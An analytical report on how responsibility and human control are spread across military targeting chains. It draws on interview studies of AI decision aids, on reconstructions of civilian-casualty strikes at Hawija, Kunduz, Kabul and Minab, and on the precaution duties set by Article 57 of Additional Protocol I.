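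Software now reaches those earlier stages too. For her University of Amsterdam thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska (2026) made field observations and carried out 16 interviews, mainly with American and Dutch military practitioners, between January 2022 and August 2024. Half of her interviewees are anonymous. The others include the commander of a US Navy unit that tested uncrewed vessels, the head of the law department at the West Point military academy, and a NATO official in charge of data science.

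Klonowska finds that AI is slow and difficult to integrate into military work, and that it often adds uncertainty. One example is the confidence score, a number indicating how likely the software's output is to be correct. Users often found these scores frustrating, and armed forces struggled to interpret them. Some forces experimented with fixing a threshold in advance so that users would reject the system less often. This can move part of the judgement to whoever sets the threshold. If a vehicle scores just above it, the person approving the attack may see only an identified target, not how close the score was to the threshold. Klonowska warns that a score does not translate directly into the legal concept of doubt, because its meaning depends on how the system performs in the conditions of use.

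She makes a similar point about dashboards, which combine many streams of data on one screen. The US Navy's Task Force 59 used one that was supposed to give a single clear view, but it relied on layers of software from many private firms. Such a display influences what users notice and therefore what they think is worth checking. They have more information than before but are less able to tell what the software has filtered out.

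Her interviews also point to people who influence attacks but have no formal say over them. Software engineers sometimes adjust systems at the front to keep them working, and designers' choices about data and models affect what a commander will regard as reasonable. A change to the software may affect hundreds of later recommendations, whereas a lawyer or pilot usually deals with one attack at a time. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately.

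She also said there that AI strongly influences operators, and that getting people to override a system when it fails has proved very difficult. Fast operations leave them no time for extra precautions. In her thesis, she asks commanders to judge whether relying on the software is reasonable in each situation. *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), another Amsterdam thesis, uses legal theory to reach a related conclusion, that people may keep the capacity to decide while software limits their choices.

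*Techno-legal tinkering in war* draws on sixteen interviews, which can reveal problems that a manual leaves out but can't measure how often those problems affect an attack. Several interviewees develop, manage or teach about these systems, and may see them differently from an analyst on duty. The university has closed the full text to the public until March 2028, so outsiders can't yet check the conclusions against the detailed interview evidence.

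*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a smaller Dutch study, examines whether a human oversight framework that Verdiesen helped develop would work for autonomous weapons in the Royal Netherlands Army. For this master's thesis at Radboud University, Schipper interviewed eleven people with operational, legal and technical jobs connected to the Dutch military and read three policy documents.

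Schipper found that the army has a culture of taking the law and personal responsibility seriously, but that autonomous weapons would expose three weaknesses. Thorough legal reviews of such weapons before use may not be feasible. Commanders might delegate decisions to a machine that cannot reliably meet the law's requirements. Reviews after an attack might no longer establish who was accountable. The framework helped identify these weaknesses but did not provide ways to fix them. Schipper also considered a second framework, Glassbox, which checks a system's observable behaviour instead of its inner workings. Glassbox was of limited use for judgements such as whether civilian harm would be excessive.

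This is a student project in one army, and nobody had tested the framework in real operations before. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what Dutch personnel expect to go wrong than of what has gone wrong. Their worries are still informative because their organisation already has clear roles and a strong legal culture. Even with those strengths, Schipper was not convinced that the army could oversee a weapon whose decisions its staff might be unable to reconstruct.

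### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The studies agree most clearly that a formal role says little about a person's real influence. The people they describe lacked different things:

| Person | Formal role | Information to judge | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal adviser asleep during a close-support request, Iraq | Reviews targets | None about this attack | None in practice |
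| Australian pilot, Iraq | Releases the bomb | Supported by a separate national review | Yes, and pilots used it |
| Air-defence crew | Supervises the system | Often plenty, with little time to interpret it | Yes, for a few seconds |
| Commander using AI recommendations | Approves the attack | Filtered by software | Yes, but may not see a reason to |
| Software engineer | None in approving attacks | Knows the system, perhaps not the target | Not over a single attack |

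The studies also suggest that haste weakens checks even while people keep their formal roles. The lawyer in Iraq was still the legal adviser on the nights when nobody woke him. Dividing the work added a check when the second reviewer had a separate source of information and the backing to refuse, as the Australians did. It added much less when one group assumed that another had identified the target. None of the studies measures whether dividing the work prevents more mistakes than it hides over a whole campaign.

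Danielsson and Ljungkvist find people shaping the process even in a highly regulated campaign, while Bode and Watts find crews with almost nothing to decide. The difference comes partly from the cases they chose, since a bomber pilot with doubts can fly home, while an air-defence crew may be killed if it waits. The disagreement over remedies is harder to reconcile. Bode and Watts treat the crew's interaction with the system at the point of use as the decisive element of control, and give less weight to earlier human control, such as in research and development. Lewis's findings support work on the whole process. A force can combine the two remedies, but if its money and training time are limited, it still has to decide which comes first.

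The studies of law also conflict. Schipper sees a strong legal culture as a protection that autonomous weapons could erode, whereas Jones's work suggests that the same culture can help attacks go ahead. Both can be right about the same headquarters, because a lawyer may make each attack less harmful while also making it easier to approve more attacks.

Researchers also disagree about whether people defer to software. Klonowska describes operators who find it hard to override a system. But in *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when many civilians were at risk.

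## Four strikes traced through the chain

Researchers who interview soldiers can learn that a check is weak, but they can seldom follow one attack from the first intelligence report to the explosion. Official investigators and journalists have traced much of that sequence for four attacks that killed civilians. Dutch aircraft bombed a workshop in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, a car in a family's courtyard in Kabul in August 2021, and a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The Hawija and Minab attacks were planned, and the other two were dynamic.

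If Ekelhof is right that control is spread over the whole targeting chain, the causes of these deaths should often lie far from the person who released the weapon. Testing this requires finding out who proposed, checked, approved and carried out each attack, which fact would have stopped it, and where that fact got lost. These attacks led to inquiries because they went badly wrong, so they can show how checks fail but not how often the same checks succeed.

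### Hawija, June 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a workshop in Hawija where Islamic State, which controlled the town, turned vehicles into bombs. The strike set off the explosives stored inside, and this second blast wrecked much of the surrounding district. In 2019 the Dutch defence ministry said about 70 people had died, but it could not tell how many were fighters and how many were civilians. Researchers from Utrecht University, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Iraqi organisation Al-Ghad later documented at least 85 civilian deaths.

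American intelligence staff had developed the target, and the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar offered it to the Dutch. The Dutch red card holder there, the officer who held the national veto, could consult a military lawyer. The officer accepted the target, and the crews flew the mission.

The planners knew that the workshop contained explosives and that a second blast was likely, but badly underestimated its size. The American method for estimating collateral damage models only the effects of the attacker's own weapon, not those of anything else that may explode at the target. Planners therefore relied on experience from earlier strikes on similar workshops, and expected the damage to stay within the industrial area. They also expected few people to be there at night, but families who had fled fighting elsewhere in Iraq were living in and around the area.

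Knowledge of either the quantity of explosives or the presence of the families might have stopped the attack. Perhaps nobody outside Islamic State knew the quantity, but people in Hawija knew about the families. A committee under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former Dutch justice minister, investigated the strike for the government and reported in January 2025. It concluded that the Dutch could have known that civilians lived near the target, and criticised their heavy dependence on American intelligence.

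| Participant | What they could know | What they could not easily check |
|---|---|---|
| American intelligence staff | The reports that identified the workshop | How much explosive it held |
| Dutch red card holder and lawyer | The target file, the damage estimate and public information about the town | The American intelligence behind the file |
| F-16 crew | The coordinates, the weapon and the view from the air | Who was asleep in the nearby buildings |
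| Officials in The Hague | What the Americans and their own officers reported | The number of dead, without people on the ground |

Unlike the Australians in Iraq in 2003, the Dutch had little intelligence of their own on which to base a refusal. They could still have asked the Americans how they had estimated the amount of explosive and when anyone had last checked who lived nearby. An ally that cannot see the raw intelligence can at least ask such questions and refuse the target if the answers are not good.

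Giving the pilots more control would have made little difference. Even with a clear view of the workshop, they could not have seen how much explosive was inside, and they would have seen few signs that families were sleeping on the dark street. The important decisions came when analysts described the area, planners judged the likely blast and the red card holder accepted the target. This fits Ekelhof's account well.

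The assessment phase also failed, at least in public. On 23 June 2015 the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that as far as the ministry knew, Dutch strikes had caused no civilian casualties. By then the ministry had received American information that this strike had probably caused some. The Dutch public learned of their country's role only in October 2019, from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. Dutch prosecutors brought no charges, and survivors have since sued the state.

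### Kunduz, October 2015

Taliban fighters captured the city of Kunduz on 28 September 2015, and American special forces helped Afghan troops retake it. In the early hours of 3 October, the Afghans wanted to clear an Afghan intelligence service building that they believed the Taliban were using. They gave its correct coordinates to the Americans, and an air controller passed them to an AC-130 gunship. The gunship instead fired on a hospital about 400 metres away that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which counted 42 dead.

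General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, set out the main findings of the military's investigation in November 2015. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, released a redacted version the following April. The errors built up in this order:

1. The gunship took off more than an hour early to help troops who were reported to be under fire. The crew left without the usual briefing and without the no-strike list, which included the hospital.
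2. An electronic system failed in flight, so the crew could not send video to headquarters or exchange messages with it by data link.
3. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at the aircraft and moved to a wider orbit, where its targeting system was less accurate. The coordinates now pointed the sensors at an empty field.
4. The crew looked for a large building that matched the controller's description, and settled on the hospital.
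5. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building. The crew trusted the description instead and stayed with the hospital.
6. About a minute before firing, the crew read the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice the match.

MSF had sent the hospital's position to American and Afghan officials a few days earlier, so the armed forces had the information they needed in time. But the crew took off without the list, and staff at Bagram did not compare the coordinates they heard with the ones they had.

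Neither the American ground commander who authorised the attack nor his air controller could see either building. They relied on the Afghans for the target and on the gunship to identify it. The crew had the best view, but without the list it relied on the controller's description. When the crew asked about the building, the people answering were therefore picturing a different one. They could truthfully confirm the description without realising that the crew was looking at a hospital.

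Campbell reported that the crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital, which suggests that not all the important decisions were made before take-off. The preparation was poor, but the crew watched the building before firing and had conflicting coordinates on board. A firm rule to stop when the coordinates and the description disagree could have prevented the attack even without the list.

At 2.20 a.m., twelve minutes after the gunship opened fire, MSF reached an American officer at Bagram by telephone. The caller knew what was wrong but could not reach the crew directly. Headquarters did not understand what was happening until 2.37, and according to Campbell the gunship had stopped firing by then.

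The military took administrative action against 16 people, including a general, ranging from counselling to letters of reprimand and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the attack a war crime because the people involved had not known the building was a hospital. MSF asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place, so the most detailed account is the military's own.

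### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. The military first said it had stopped a car bomb on its way to the airport. Nearly three weeks later, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

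The strike was dynamic, and Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, described it as self-defence. American forces were in the last days of their evacuation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another attack that might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews saw a white Corolla near a building that analysts associated with Islamic State, and followed it for about eight hours. The commander of a strike cell then approved an attack on the car.

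Said reviewed the strike and announced in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Once the staff believed the car was a threat, ordinary events looked like preparations for an attack. When Ahmadi's colleagues loaded water containers into the car, the people watching thought they might be explosives. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, so the match with the intelligence warning was weak evidence.

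More observation did little to correct this mistake. Several drones watched the car, but their crews and analysts all started from the same suspicion. Anyone who had called the aid organisation or recognised its office would have started from a different assumption. Ahmadi's employer could have identified him at once, but the strike cell did not know whom to ask because it did not know who he was.

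Said found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the drone launched the missile, although he stressed how easy this was to miss in real time. CNN reported in September 2021, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had warned that civilians, including children, were probably present, but only seconds before the missile hit. If so, someone outside the strike cell recognised the danger too late for the cell to act on it.

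As far as is known, no one in the chain knew who Ahmadi was. The child was on the screen, but the people in the strike cell did not see a child. Said recommended that strike cells bring in someone to challenge the shared interpretation, improve communication with supporting staff elsewhere and review how they check for civilians. These measures would do more to help a strike cell spot a child than to identify a man like Ahmadi, because someone challenging the interpretation might have looked harder at the courtyard but would not have known who he was either.

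The assessment after the strike repeated the error. Officials pointed to a second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car, but McKenzie later said a gas tank had probably caused the explosion. Records *The New York Times* obtained in 2023 showed that analysts had concluded within about three hours that the strike had killed at least three children, but the public denials continued for much longer. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

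### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while it was in session. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base.

There is still no official final count of the dead. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same total and the same number of children, citing an investigation by Drop Site News. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more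 than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

In March, an Iranian-American journalist who spoke to Fox News for *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* doubted the Iranian figures, partly because some locals mentioned dead boys at what everyone called a girls' school. EFE's later count was 47 girls and 73 boys. Both attended the school, so that reason for doubt no longer holds. Airwars, a monitoring group, says in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it has also recorded victims' names and ages from public sources.

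This was a planned attack, and the school was on the list of targets for the first day. The fullest account of how it got there comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. Together with earlier reports, it gives the following sequence:

1. Years before the war, American intelligence recorded the whole site as a military compound.
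2. Builders separated the school from the base. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays *The New York Times*, dates the barrier and the school's own entrance to 2016. Satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings.
3. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting.
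4. Central Command produced coordinates for the strike from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.
5. Staff entered the site, still under its old classification, into Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. It came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
6. The target passed the remaining reviews, and a ship or submarine launched the missiles.

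The decisive fact was that the building was now a school. Anyone could have seen this in commercial satellite images, and the school operated openly. At least one American analyst had recorded the changes to the site, but the information was lost between the analyst's notes and the targeting database nearly seven years before the attack. Later vetting should have caught the error, but reviewers evidently either did not compare the old record with a recent image or did not understand what the image showed. The public accounts do not name the person who approved the target.

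The launch crew could not correct the error. A Tomahawk flies to a position someone has selected, often hundreds of kilometres away, and the crew cannot see the building. The crew was in a similar situation to Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, but even farther from the target.

Haste weakened the checks in a planned attack too. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this left less time to finalise targets. If the target record was old, staff might have had years to notice the school, but the final review apparently happened under the kind of pressure associated with dynamic targeting.

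The Pentagon had also cut teams that might have provided a second check. It had built them up after the Kabul strike to reduce harm to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. According to the Los Angeles Times, Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake. Still, these teams started by studying the civilians around a target, while other staff were checking a military site against a list.

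A United Nations fact-finding mission published its own findings on 17 September 2026. It interviewed 73 people for a report that also covered Iran's treatment of protesters, and it examined satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's finding that the first missile hit the school's lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or accidental damage from an attack on the base.

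The mission found that the Americans had aimed at the building without doing enough to verify what it was, which does not mean they knew it was a school. It saw this as recklessness that went "beyond mere negligence", and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It also found no evidence of military use of the school (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The US State Department rejected the report.

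The two inquiries appear to differ over why the site was a target. The UN mission wrote that American forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, whereas the Pentagon officials emphasised the site's old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Both could be true, if staff received a report about a commander and looked up the compound in an outdated record. But each explanation implies a different missing check. Staff could have corrected the record by looking at images from any of the previous eight years, but they would have needed current intelligence to confirm that a commander was present.

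The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack in remarks to the House of Representatives, according to ABC Color. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but had published no results by July.

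In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the November elections, though officials had not made a final decision on timing (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. At the end of November, nine months after the attack, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions. No disciplinary results are public either.

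### Did AI play a part at Minab?

An early *New York Times* report, relayed by ARY News in March, traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated information about the site. The UN mission cited civil society groups that also considered outdated intelligence, along with poor verification, the most likely explanation. Someone working only from paper maps and files could have made the same mistake.

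The later account keeps the old data as part of the explanation and adds software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff manage an attack from the choice of targets onwards. Before the war on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but investigators have not explained why.

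Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract's terms. Palantir has an obvious interest in this account, and the officials may also have reasons to mention software, since doing so spreads the blame beyond their organisation.

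| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | The UN mission, weapons experts and a preliminary Pentagon finding that NPR and Reuters confirmed | Firm, though the government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The target record was outdated | Satellite images and officials in several reports | Firm |
| The site went through Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Likely |
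| Staff trusted Maven to catch outdated records | The same officials | Plausible, but unpublished |
| AI mistook the school for a base or chose it independently | None in these accounts | Not established |

The site was already wrongly classified when staff entered it into Maven. If the officials are right, the software then contributed to the failure by moving the record along quickly and by giving people a reason to assume that something had already checked it. Officials have not explained whether the software or staff ranked the school, so it remains unclear how it came to be among the recommended targets.

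Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software could help with the kind of check that failed at Minab, but it does not establish that Maven was supposed to do this before the attack. Staff could also place the same mistaken trust in the new functions, and stop comparing records with recent images because they believe the software does it for them.

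Published records could settle much of this. Maven presumably keeps some log of what staff entered, what the software recommended and who opened which file. From it, investigators could see whether anyone looked at a current image of the building and how long each review took. Until the Pentagon releases such evidence, nobody outside the investigation can know whether AI caused the strike or played any part in it.

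### How the failures compare

| Strike | Decisive fact | Who had it | Where it got lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija | Families lived close to a very large store of explosives | Residents knew about the families; perhaps only Islamic State knew the amount | Before the Dutch review, which relied on the American file |
| Kunduz | The building was a hospital | MSF and the headquarters at Bagram | At take-off, and again when the crew reported the coordinates |
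| Kabul | The driver was an aid worker, and children were in the courtyard | His employer and family; the children appeared on video | In the interpretation of the video, and possibly in a late warning |
| Minab | The building was a school | Local people, and at least one American analyst who had noticed the changes | Between the analyst's system and the targeting database |

Missing information is the hardest of these failures to correct within the targeting chain. At Hawija, more reviewers with the same file would not have known how much explosive the workshop held. Someone would have had to treat the uncertainty as a reason to wait, choose another method or assume a much larger blast. The same applies to Ahmadi's identity in Kabul. Adding people to the chain helps in such cases only if they bring another source of information or have the authority to insist on one.

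When somebody in the organisation already has the necessary information, the remedy can be much simpler. At Kunduz, software that checked every reported coordinate against the no-strike list could have raised an alarm before the first shot. At Minab, connecting two databases might have been enough, provided somebody read the analyst's note. These failures are evidence against dividing the work, because one person with both pieces of information would probably have noticed the problem. That doesn't mean one person could do all the work of targeting.

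Checks that rely on earlier checks are more misleading, because they make an attack look better examined than it is. The Dutch accepted a target on the basis of an American assessment. At Minab, some staff apparently assumed that the software would find outdated records, while the company assumed that the government had supplied sound ones. In Kabul, several crews and analysts watched the same car, but they shared a belief about it, so their opinions were not independent. If a dozen people sign off on a planned strike, it would be more useful to know how many of them looked at new information than how many signed.

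Some people had the right information but could not stop the attack. The MSF caller reached the armed forces within twelve minutes but did not reach the crew. If CNN's sources are right, the warning about civilians in Kabul came after the missile had been launched. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab is not known to have had any say in the target list. Giving such people a quick route to someone with authority would cost little compared with the rest of the system, though commanders would have to accept some false alarms and lost targets.

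Ekelhof's approach explains Hawija and Minab much better than a test of the operator would. The weapons hit the buildings that staff had selected, and the people who released them had little chance of discovering the error. The approach explains Kunduz and Kabul less well. Poor preparation and faulty intelligence put the crews in a bad position, but the gunship crew had reason for doubt and the drone's video showed a child. In those attacks, a better decision near the end of the chain could still have saved people.

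## Who owes the legal duties before an attack

At Kunduz and Minab, someone in the attacking force had recorded a fact that should have stopped the attack, but the people who approved or carried out the attack did not use that information. Whether such a fact counts against the force in law depends on who must gather information before an attack and how hard they must try. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states.

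Article 57 starts with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. It then gives three tasks to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to limit harm to civilians
- refrain from launching an attack if they may expect it to cause excessive civilian harm

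The duty to stop an attack is worded differently, without specifying who must act. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC's outline of the article also lists this duty separately from those of planners and decision-makers.

The duties are split for a practical reason. In 1973, the ICRC explained that people who launch an attack needed a duty of their own because observations made during planning might prove partly wrong and the situation might have changed since. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, recounts this explanation from the drafting records in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

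### Who plans or decides

When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commands could realistically carry out the planners' duties. Switzerland ratified it in 1982 with a reservation that limited these duties to commanders at battalion or group level and above. The ICRC's 1987 commentary acknowledged that the wording could place a heavy burden on junior officers, but said that a large majority of delegations had wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide.

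Limiting the duties to officers above a certain rank would leave nobody with the duty to verify the target when a junior officer is the only person deciding. The best reason for such a limit is that a lieutenant under fire has no satellite images or legal adviser, but the duties already allow for this because they require only what is "feasible", meaning practically possible.

Under the British military manual, by contrast, the duties fall on anyone with discretion in how the attack is carried out. They can therefore extend from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Sari considers this the better view and now the dominant one among states. A speaker at a Sanremo round table, in remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), also rejected limiting the duty by level of command and said it falls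 on people who have the authority and the practical capability to take the precaution.

When Britain joined the Protocol, it similarly stated that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. The statement is reprinted in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998).

Under these tests, Ekelhof's F-16 pilot has so little discretion that he may not count as someone who plans or decides. He can still decline to press the switch, so he owes the duty to cancel, although he is unlikely to see a reason to do so through cloud at night. An analyst who builds the folder on a target arguably helps to plan the attack, but it is much harder to describe an analyst as a planner if they write a general report on a district without knowing that anyone intends to bomb it.

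### Which declarations still stand

Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. Its entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, now contains only its acceptance of an international fact-finding commission. The register still lists statements by Austria, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom on the information a commander may rely on, but none of them sets a minimum rank.

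The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but customary international law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding, still applies to them. The ICRC matches the duties in Article 57 to Rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law. It regards most of these rules as binding in wars against armed groups too, which the Protocol does not normally cover. Sari also treats the duty to verify as customary. The American manual on the law of war lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of target information among the feasible precautions. The basic duty is therefore much the same whether or not a state has ratified the Protocol, but states disagree about how much certainty it requires.

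### What a reasonable commander must know

Britain, Canada and Spain define "feasible" in almost the same words, as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The ICRC had proposed a stricter draft, under which planners "shall ensure" that targets were military objectives. Britain and others objected that nobody could guarantee this, and the conference adopted a feasibility standard instead. A commander can therefore hit the wrong building without breaking the rule, provided the checks on the target met that standard.

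Courts judge that effort from the commander's position at the time. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, appeal judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing effectively to military action. The earlier Hostages Case, a trial of German generals after the Second World War, gave rise to the "Rendulic rule", named after one of the defendants. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that under this rule people are judged only on their own assessment of the information reasonably available to them when they planned, authorised or carried out the action. Infantry clearing a trench may therefore have to recognise that an enemy soldier is too badly wounded to fight, while a helicopter crew overhead would not.

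The rule protects people who make honest mistakes, but the words "reasonably available" mean that it does not protect those who simply failed to ask. National declarations differ on which information counts. Austria refers to information "actually available" at the time of the decision, while Britain and Canada refer to information "reasonably available". Belgium includes information the commander could feasibly have obtained. If a report lay unread in the next office, an Austrian commander could argue that it was not actually available, while a Belgian commander would have to explain why nobody fetched it.

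States also disagree about how sure a commander must be. The ICRC's commentary tells planners to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic in war. Sari sets out several national positions:

- Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial.
- Norway requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful.
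- France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty.
- The United States asks for an honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation.

Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake, rather than on one fixed threshold. This is sensible, but it makes the commander more dependent on other people, because a commander who doesn't know that families live next door cannot tell how sure to be.

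### When an analyst knows and the commander does not

Article 57 contains no rule for combining what different members of a force know. A workable test would count a fact if a reasonably organised staff would have got it to the decision-maker in time. A narrower test that counted only the commander's own knowledge would let a staff protect its commander by withholding bad news. No large force could comply with a broader test that counted every fact known to anyone in uniform, because someone in the force will usually have relevant local knowledge.

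Several authorities that Sari cites implicitly support this position. A leading commentary on the Protocol by Bothe, Partsch and Solf says commanders have a continuing obligation to give high priority to collecting, evaluating and disseminating target intelligence. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Danish and Norwegian manuals add that the duty continues after a target is put on an approved list, because staff must keep reassessing the target until the attack. These sources make the commander responsible for ensuring that analysts' knowledge is passed on, though none treats that knowledge as automatically the commander's.

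In this invented case, an enemy unit has been assembling drones in the west wing of a disused textile mill, and a force plans to bomb the mill tonight. Five people each know something the others do not.

| Person | What only this person knows | Why it is not enough to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | The unit moved most of its equipment out two nights ago. | The remaining equipment may still make the mill a military objective. |
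| Liaison officer | An aid agency is sheltering 60 people in "the old mill". | The district has three old mills. |
| Weaponeer | The chosen bomb will bring down both wings. | The target folder describes the east wing as empty. |
| Commander | Destroying a working drone workshop would delay an enemy offensive. | This is a reason to attack. |
| Pilot | There are lights in the east wing. | They could belong to a night shift. |

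Anyone who had all five facts would see that the attack would probably kill dozens of civilians in order to destroy some leftover equipment.

The commander decides on the attack, so she owes all three of the planners' duties. She should ask how old the information in the folder is, even if it describes a busy workshop and an empty east wing and approving the attack seems reasonable. If the analyst's report has been in the shared system for two days and nobody has checked, she will find it hard to argue that the force did everything feasible.

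The weaponeer helps to plan the attack, so he must look for a way to limit the harm. He should tell the commander that the bomb will destroy both wings, and look for a smaller one that would spare the east wing. The analyst must correct the folder if he is working on this target. But if he only follows the drone unit's movements and has never heard of the planned attack, he is hardly planning it, and whoever runs the intelligence staff must make sure his report reaches the targeteers.

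The liaison officer knows the most important fact, but she neither plans the attack nor decides on it, so the planners' duties probably do not bind her. She has to pass the fact on only if her orders require it. The pilot can stop the attack. The lights alone hardly make it apparent that the attack would be unlawful, but a careful pilot would report them and ask whether anyone could explain them.

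Whether the force as a whole did everything feasible depends on when the aid agency's message arrived and where it went. Suppose it arrived three days ago with exact coordinates, but stayed in the liaison office because nobody had told that office to share such messages with the targeting staff. All five people may have acted reasonably on what they had, but the force did not do everything feasible. The commanders who organised the staff this way are at fault. They did so months earlier, for a different operation, but the message was still available to the force.

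Now suppose the message arrived four minutes before the pilot released the bomb, and the liaison officer telephoned the operations room at once. If the message reached the commander while she could still contact the pilot, she had to stop the attack. If it reached her too late, the force may have complied with the law even though the civilians died.

Judging a force this way would require courts and investigators to decide how a reasonable staff shares information, which is harder than reading one commander's file. It could also lead a force to send its commanders everything, and an important message could then get lost among hundreds of others unless somebody picks out the facts that could change the decision.

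### A duty of the process or of one person?

Some lawyers assess legal compliance by examining the targeting process as well as the reasoning of the person who approves the attack. Geoffrey Corn, an American legal scholar, argued in a 2015 article that the process is itself a precaution and that lawyers tend to overlook its value. Tim McFarland, in the chapter *Targeting Law* (2020), identifies what humans and autonomous systems each contribute at every step of a six-step targeting process. He argues that people would still be involved in attacks with autonomous weapons. According to Sari, McFarland also finds no explicit legal requirement for a human, rather than software, to complete any particular step.

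Jonathan Kwik's thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, focuses on the commander and provides flowcharts for deploying autonomous weapons lawfully. Kwik's earlier article, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains this focus. A commander who understands the weapon and its surroundings, and who can limit the conditions of its use, can predict what it will do and so can fairly be held responsible for the result.

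A process has clear advantages for verification because nobody can personally study the images, intercepts and building plans behind every target. In the mill case, a rule that liaison messages go into the target folder would protect the sixty people better than a more conscientious commander would.

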